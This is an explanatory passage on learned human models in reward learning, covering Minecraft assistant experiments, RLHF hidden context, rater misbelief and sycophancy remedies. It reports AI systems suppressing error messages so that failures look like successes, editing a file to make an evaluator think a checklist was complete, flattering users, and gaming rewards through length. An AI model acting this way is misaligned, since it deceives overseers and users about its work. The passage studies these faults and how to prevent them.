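Laidlaw and colleagues also tested each assistant with human models other than the one it trained with. The table covers four of the eight models. In the last column, the simulated builder is the piKL model, which needs 250 actions when it builds alone.

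| Human model | Prediction error on real people | House finished after 10 minutes, alone | Builder's actions with an assistant trained on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 230 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 215 |
| Cloned, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 204 |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% | 183 |
| Real people | | 80% | |

The error is cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that a model assigns to what people did. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a model that spread probability evenly over the game's roughly 20,000 actions would score about 10. The approximately Boltzmann-rational model did worse than this. It builds far too quickly and assigns very little probability to what real people do.

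The cloned model predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate, and it builds much more slowly than people do. The piKL model predicts almost as well and builds at nearly a human pace. The assistant trained with piKL does better in the last column partly because it was tested with the same model it trained with. The cloned model needs 200 actions to build alone. When it was the builder instead, assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models still saved only 8 or 9 actions, while those trained with the cloned and piKL models saved 34 and 41.

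Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained on the piKL model for the test with real users. Each of 16 participants built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. The researchers didn't tell them which assistant was which.

Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone (one-sided p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human player (90 per cent confidence intervals of ±0.3 to ±0.5). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

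The user study supports the method as a whole more than it supports this particular human model. The two artificial assistants differed in their training algorithm as well as in how they used human data, and no participant played with an assistant trained on the PPO human model. The evidence that the human model matters this much therefore comes from simulated builders. The algorithm matters too. With the same human model, an assistant trained with PPO built at most 7 per cent of the house, compared with 27 per cent for AssistanceZero.

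### Whether a learned human model contains a grain of truth

In these experiments, learning the human model from data improved predictions, and the learned reward also became more accurate when Hong and colleagues moved their human model towards a policy cloned from real players. This approach seems to remove the need to guess which biases people have, but it requires recordings of people whose reward functions are known. In Minecraft, the researchers knew the players' reward functions because they gave them the blueprints.

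Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply inside the game, because the researchers stipulate the reward and only have to learn the planner. The normative assumption is now that people following somebody else's blueprint build the same way as people with their own plans. That is plausible for houses but less so for the doughnut eater, since asking a volunteer to pretend that doughnuts are bad for her wouldn't produce the temptation that makes her eat them.

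A learned model can also fail the grain-of-truth condition by giving zero probability to an action that a real person takes. The search in piKL gives zero probability to any action it doesn't try, so a single such action makes the model's prediction error infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues prevented infinite errors by using a related distribution that gives every action some probability, but this doesn't put the true process among the hypotheses. Suppose a user puts up scaffolding that she means to take down later. The repaired model gives a small probability to her placing each block, but may have no hypothesis in which the blocks are scaffolding. The assistant could then conclude that they belong to the house, and add more.

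Whether the model has such a hypothesis depends on the recordings, which cover 18 building sessions by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The cloned models have memory, so they can represent a mixture of people with different skill levels. In effect, this is a prior over kinds of people, with weights derived from those five. The prior over goals is similarly limited because it comes from a collection of houses, and a user might want a bridge. The reward counts only blocks, so it doesn't account for a user who would enjoy putting on the roof herself.

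So when the human model is learned, whether it meets the grain-of-truth condition depends on the training set. Learning the model is still better than writing a formula when the designer can assign goals. A model based on five people was good enough to help 16 participants. It is also easier to notice that a set of recordings contains few beginners, and to record more of them, than to notice that a formula leaves out a bias. But more recordings help only if each one is labelled with the right goal. If researchers recorded the doughnut eater at home and labelled every doughnut she ate as something she wanted, the model would only learn the same error more precisely from a larger data set.

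## Evidence from language models trained on human feedback

Unlike the Minecraft researchers, a company that trains a chatbot on human feedback has no record of its raters' goals, so it can't check the learned reward directly. But it can observe how the trained chatbot behaves, and a wrong human model would produce some of the faults that users and researchers have found.

### Where the two assumptions sit

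A typical reward model is a pretrained language model with a new final layer. The network $f$ turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a long list of numbers, and the final layer multiplies these by weights $W$ and adds them up:

$$r(x,y) = f(x,y)^\top W$$

Training adjusts both parts so that the Bradley–Terry human model predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. As in Christiano and colleagues' method, the choice of network and a penalty on large weights or scores act as a prior. The choice of inputs does too, because a reward model that receives only the prompt and the answer has no hypothesis in which the score depends on who is asking. Like Xu and colleagues' learned starting parameters, the pretrained network also makes some reward functions much easier to reach than others.

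Of these, only the penalty closely matches a prior. If training adds the squared scores to the loss, it finds the most probable reward function under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses a version in which the penalty keeps a fixed weight relative to the average loss per comparison, which amounts to a Gaussian prior that narrows as the data grow. Under Bayes' rule, the prior would stay the same however many comparisons arrive. The pretrained network is less like a prior, because it assigns no probabilities to reward functions and the result also depends on how long training runs.

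Training also produces a single reward function instead of a posterior, so it does not measure the uncertainty that makes a robot defer in the off-switch game.

Developers now use several kinds of feedback besides paid raters' comparisons:

- ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to train on these clicks, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.
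- Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and fits the chatbot itself to the comparisons, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry formula.
- Some developers have a language model judge answers against written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution. The judge's own training may have used human feedback.
- For mathematics and programming, automatic checks can replace raters. DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) partly on whether answers were correct, and used preference-based reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness. An automatic check needs no human model, but it is a hand-written reward function and can leave things out as any other can.

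### Raters who want different things

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' answers but is missing from the reward model's input. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. The chatbot has to decide whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20 per cent it is worth 20. On average, mentioning the grant is worth

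$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$$

But four out of five comparisons favour leaving it out, so the fitted reward for leaving it out is higher by $\ln 4$, or 1.39.

If the information were worth only 2 to low-income students, the average would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be right, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

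With more than two answers, the fitted reward ranks them by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, the Borda count of $a$ is its average share against all the answers:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The theorem assumes that raters compare random pairs and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Suppose 60 per cent of raters are expert programmers, who like code alone best, then code with a short explanation, then a long tutorial. The other 40 per cent are beginners, who like code with a short explanation best, then the tutorial, then code alone.

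| Answer | Against code alone | Against short explanation | Against long tutorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Short explanation | 40% | | 100% | 1.4 |
| Long tutorial | 40% | 0% | | 0.4 |

The fitted reward ranks the short explanation first and predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer it to code alone, but 60 per cent actually prefer the code. The code would have won if the company had left out the tutorial, which is nobody's first choice. The ranking therefore depends on which other answers the company includes. Raters also have a reason to lie, because the experts could make the code win by claiming to prefer the tutorial to the short explanation.

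If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the fitted reward still ranks answers by average utility, under mild conditions. It can fail to do so when people disagree more about some answers than about others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found the effect in real data. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but a reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which criterion the rater used. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25 per cent for one trained on both. Training on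 the harmlessness data alone doesn't solve the problem, because that model did no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software and raters see only a log. The assistant can install the software normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that suppresses error messages. A failed installation is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth $-(5+r)$, where $r$ is the extra harm from hiding it. Not attempting the installation is worth 0.

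When the log contains neither an error nor a confirmation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she gives hiding a probability $p$, she scores the silent log at $-p(5+r)$ and an honest error message at −5. Hiding the error therefore looks better to her whenever

$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 5$ and $p = 0.3$, she scores the silent log at −3, although the hidden failure is worth −10. Successful installations look the same whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so RLHF trains it to suppress them.

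Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and raters tend to assume that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to prove that it did the work by printing a long log that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this fault overjustification and the earlier one deceptive inflation. They prove that if the log depends only on what happened, and standard RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to a truly optimal one, the chosen policy has at least one of these faults.

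The learner would remove part of the error by modelling what raters believe. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it would replace the value of what happened with the value the rater expects given the log. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had chosen a suboptimal action, and the learner chose the best action in three. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to identify the true reward function, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The ratings therefore depend only on the average reward of the two outcomes, and a reward function that scores suppression very highly and normal installation very low fits them as well as the true one. The theory predicted the same ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attribute that result to luck.

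Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the belief model causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. The constant of proportionality can be large if different outcomes lead to nearly the same beliefs.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs in terms of features, because nobody can list those beliefs for every possible sequence of events. It uses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters approved when the hand was in front of the ball because, from the camera's angle, it sometimes seemed to be holding it. Standard reward learning credits that approval to hovering, but a learner given the raters' beliefs can credit it to grasping. If every video looks like a grasp, however, the ratings contain no information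 about the value of hovering.

The belief model doesn't have to match the rater's own features exactly, as long as it can represent every reward function and every pattern of feedback that the true belief model allows, and its beliefs about the observations cover the combinations of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large language model. The proposal is theoretical, and someone would still have to check that the features capture what raters believe.

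Lang and Forré cite two studies as evidence of this kind of error in language models. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), a language model edited a file so that a simulated evaluator wrongly believed a checklist was complete. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that trained models could convince people with limited time or expertise that answers and programs were better than they were.

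### Raters who score means as ends

People often judge a step by where it leads. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines what happens when a machine treats such judgements as if they were about the step itself. The paper's mathematical example has three states, which can represent a simplified version of an AI therapist it also discusses. The therapist waits for a patient (worth 0), with a 1 per cent chance each day that one arrives. It then leads an unpleasant exercise (worth −1), in which the patient resists a compulsion for a minute. The next day it can either repeat the exercise or move on to the patient's recovery (worth 100 here), and then wait for a new patient.

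The value of a state includes the rewards that follow it. Relative to waiting, the exercise has a value of about 97 and recovery about 99. Suppose the learned reward $\hat r$ mixes a share $\kappa$ of this value $V$ into the true reward:

$$\hat r = (1-\kappa)\,r + \kappa V$$

The table gives the result when $\kappa$ is only 3 per cent.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | −1 | 1.94 |
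| Recovery | 100 | 99.97 |
| Daily average, moving on to recovery | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Daily average, repeating the exercise forever | −1 | 1.94 |

Recovery still has by far the highest learned reward, but the therapist can't reach it often because it has to wait for new patients, while it can repeat the exercise every day. A policy that maximises the learned reward therefore never lets the patient recover, which is the worst possible outcome by the true reward. The switch occurs when $\kappa$ is just above 2 per cent.

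RLHF could mix in much more than that. Marklund and colleagues prove that if raters compare single steps from the same state and account for later rewards, the standard method learns $V$ itself, up to a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture. This error differs from the one in the regret model, where the learned reward is an advantage and the best policy in the original environment stays the same.

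The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and low-reward but useful ones are easy to revisit. They cite experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) in which an agent trained on a learned reward for the video game Montezuma's Revenge climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top. They also suggest that if people want a machine to switch itself off, and the learned reward increases with each step towards doing so, the machine may keep taking steps and never finish.

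These examples are games and hypothetical cases, so they are weaker evidence about language models than the studies of misled raters. A chatbot scored on one answer at a time has no intermediate state to return to. The risk is greater for systems that do long tasks or hold long conversations.

### Sycophancy and other shortcuts

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought that this and other changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its standard tests and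 a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before release.

A fault like this could come from a wrong human model, too little data, or over-optimisation (training a chatbot so hard on an imperfect reward that it learns to exploit the reward's errors). Researchers could help separate these causes by comparing the reward model's scores with ratings from both the usual raters and careful judges who have more time and information.

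| Main cause | Agreement with usual raters on new comparisons | Agreement with careful judges | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong human model | High | Low | Better-informed raters, or a better model of them |
| Too little data | Low | Low | More varied comparisons |
| Over-optimisation | High for ordinary answers, low for the trained chatbot's | Same pattern | Less optimisation, or comparisons of the new answers |

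Over-optimisation occurs only when the reward model has errors. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight $\tau$ times the KL divergence of the trained chatbot from the original one. The best policy then multiplies the original probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\tau)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales. Suppose the original chatbot flatters the user 1 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores flattering answers 5 points higher than equally good plain ones. The trained chatbot then flatters 60 per cent of the time with $\tau = 1$, but less than 3 per cent of the time with $\tau = 5$. A stronger penalty reduces flattery whatever caused the reward model's error, so the improvement doesn't identify the cause.

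In the GPT-4o case, trial users liked the update, but some experts had doubts. This best fits a wrong human model, because OpenAI treated a click of approval as evidence that the answer was good for the user. More clicks of the same kind would probably have strengthened the error. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account isn't enough to determine how much the clicks contributed or whether over-optimisation made the problem worse.

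*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) groups sycophancy with length and an agreeable tone as shortcuts, which are features that correlate with raters' choices in the training data but that developers do not want to reward. Length is the easiest of these to measure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. A small standard reward model trained on 40,000 comparisons chose the better answer in only 34 per cent of these pairs, compared with 76 per cent of easy pairs. The correlation between its scores and answer length was 0.49.

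This could be a data problem. If good answers in the training set are usually longer, a reward model may need many unusual examples to learn that length itself doesn't matter. It could also be a problem with the human model, if raters choose longer answers because they look more thorough. With ten times as much training data, the standard model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset rose from 69 to 72 per cent, but this overall gain doesn't isolate the effect of length. A cleaner test would measure accuracy on the difficult pairs at both data sizes, and have careful judges compare answers that differ in length but not in content.

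### What the recent remedies change

Bayesian reward models improve the prior and track uncertainty. In Duan and colleagues' version, a reward is the sum of many factors, each multiplied by a weight that is the same for all answers. No factor or weight can be negative, and the prior favours values near zero, so only a few factors matter for any answer. The human model is still Bradley–Terry.

This prior seems to help when data are scarce. On one standard benchmark, the new model did as well with 1,000 comparisons as the standard one with 20,000. Although it also cut the correlation with length to 0.12, its reported total and its scores on the other pairs imply that it chose the better answer in only about 36 per cent of the difficult pairs.

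Duan and colleagues also tested for over-optimisation by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As selection became stronger, the answers chosen by the standard model eventually scored lower on a separate "gold" reward model, while those chosen by the new model did not. This test would miss any error that a reward model shares with the gold model. In a small human evaluation, two experts compared 50 pairs of answers. They preferred a chatbot trained with the new reward model 51 per cent of the time, and the same chatbot before that training 31 per cent of the time. The evaluation did not include a chatbot trained with a standard reward model, so the improvement may not come from the new prior.

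Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and check where they disagree. Either method can warn developers about unfamiliar answers, but neither reveals a mistake that all the hypotheses share. In the Pell Grant example, 10,000 comparisons would put the reward for leaving the grant out at 1.39 above the reward for mentioning it, with a standard deviation of only 0.025. Several reward models trained on those comparisons would agree. They would correctly predict what most raters choose but give the higher reward to the answer that does less good, because none of them can represent two groups with different needs.

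**Distributional preference learning**, the remedy from Siththaranjan and colleagues, changes the human model by giving each answer a range of possible utilities. In one version, each answer $a$ has a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the predicted share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$p(a,b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The standard deviations represent disagreement caused by hidden context, so they don't shrink to zero with more data. On the Anthropic dataset, the method detected the mixture of two questions without seeing the labels. The share of variation explained by the answers themselves was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the combined data.

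A developer can use these ranges to avoid answers that some raters might strongly dislike. When the researchers scored each answer by a value near the bottom of its range, a second version of the method rated the harmful answer higher on 13 per cent of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25 per cent for the standard model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model. But scoring answers this way could make the Pell Grant case worse, because raters disagree more about an answer that mentions the grant, and the lower score would make a chatbot even more likely to leave it out. The formula also can't recover how much each group cares, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves the predictions unchanged.

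**Penalties on shortcuts** restrict which features the reward can depend on. Ye and colleagues add a term to the training loss that grows with the squared correlation between the reward and each shortcut on a list. A program can measure length, and a language model can rate tone or sycophancy. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar data and less reliance on shortcuts in the chatbots they trained. The list has to be written in advance, so the method misses any shortcut that nobody thought to include. The penalty can also remove a useful correlation. If complete medical answers really are longer than incomplete ones, a good reward should be correlated with length. Someone has to judge whether length is a shortcut or a sign of quality, because the comparisons don't settle it.

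Testing the Bradley–Terry formula directly would sometimes show that every model in the class is wrong. The formula requires the log-odds of preferring $A$ to $C$ to equal the log-odds for $A$ over $B$ plus those for $B$ over $C$. Among the programmers, 60 per cent prefer code alone to the short explanation, and everyone prefers the short explanation to the tutorial. The formula implies that practically everyone prefers code alone to the tutorial, but only 60 per cent do. Developers could look for such mismatches by collecting many ratings of the same few answers.

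This test would not detect the errors that Lang and Marklund describe. A rater who judges by what she believes can fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly if the formula uses the value she expects based on the log instead of the value of the real outcome. The same is true of a rater who scores single steps by their long-term value. In both cases the reward model can predict every new comparison as well as possible, so neither more ratings nor a better estimate of uncertainty will expose the error. For the software assistant, someone would have to check on the computer whether the installation worked.
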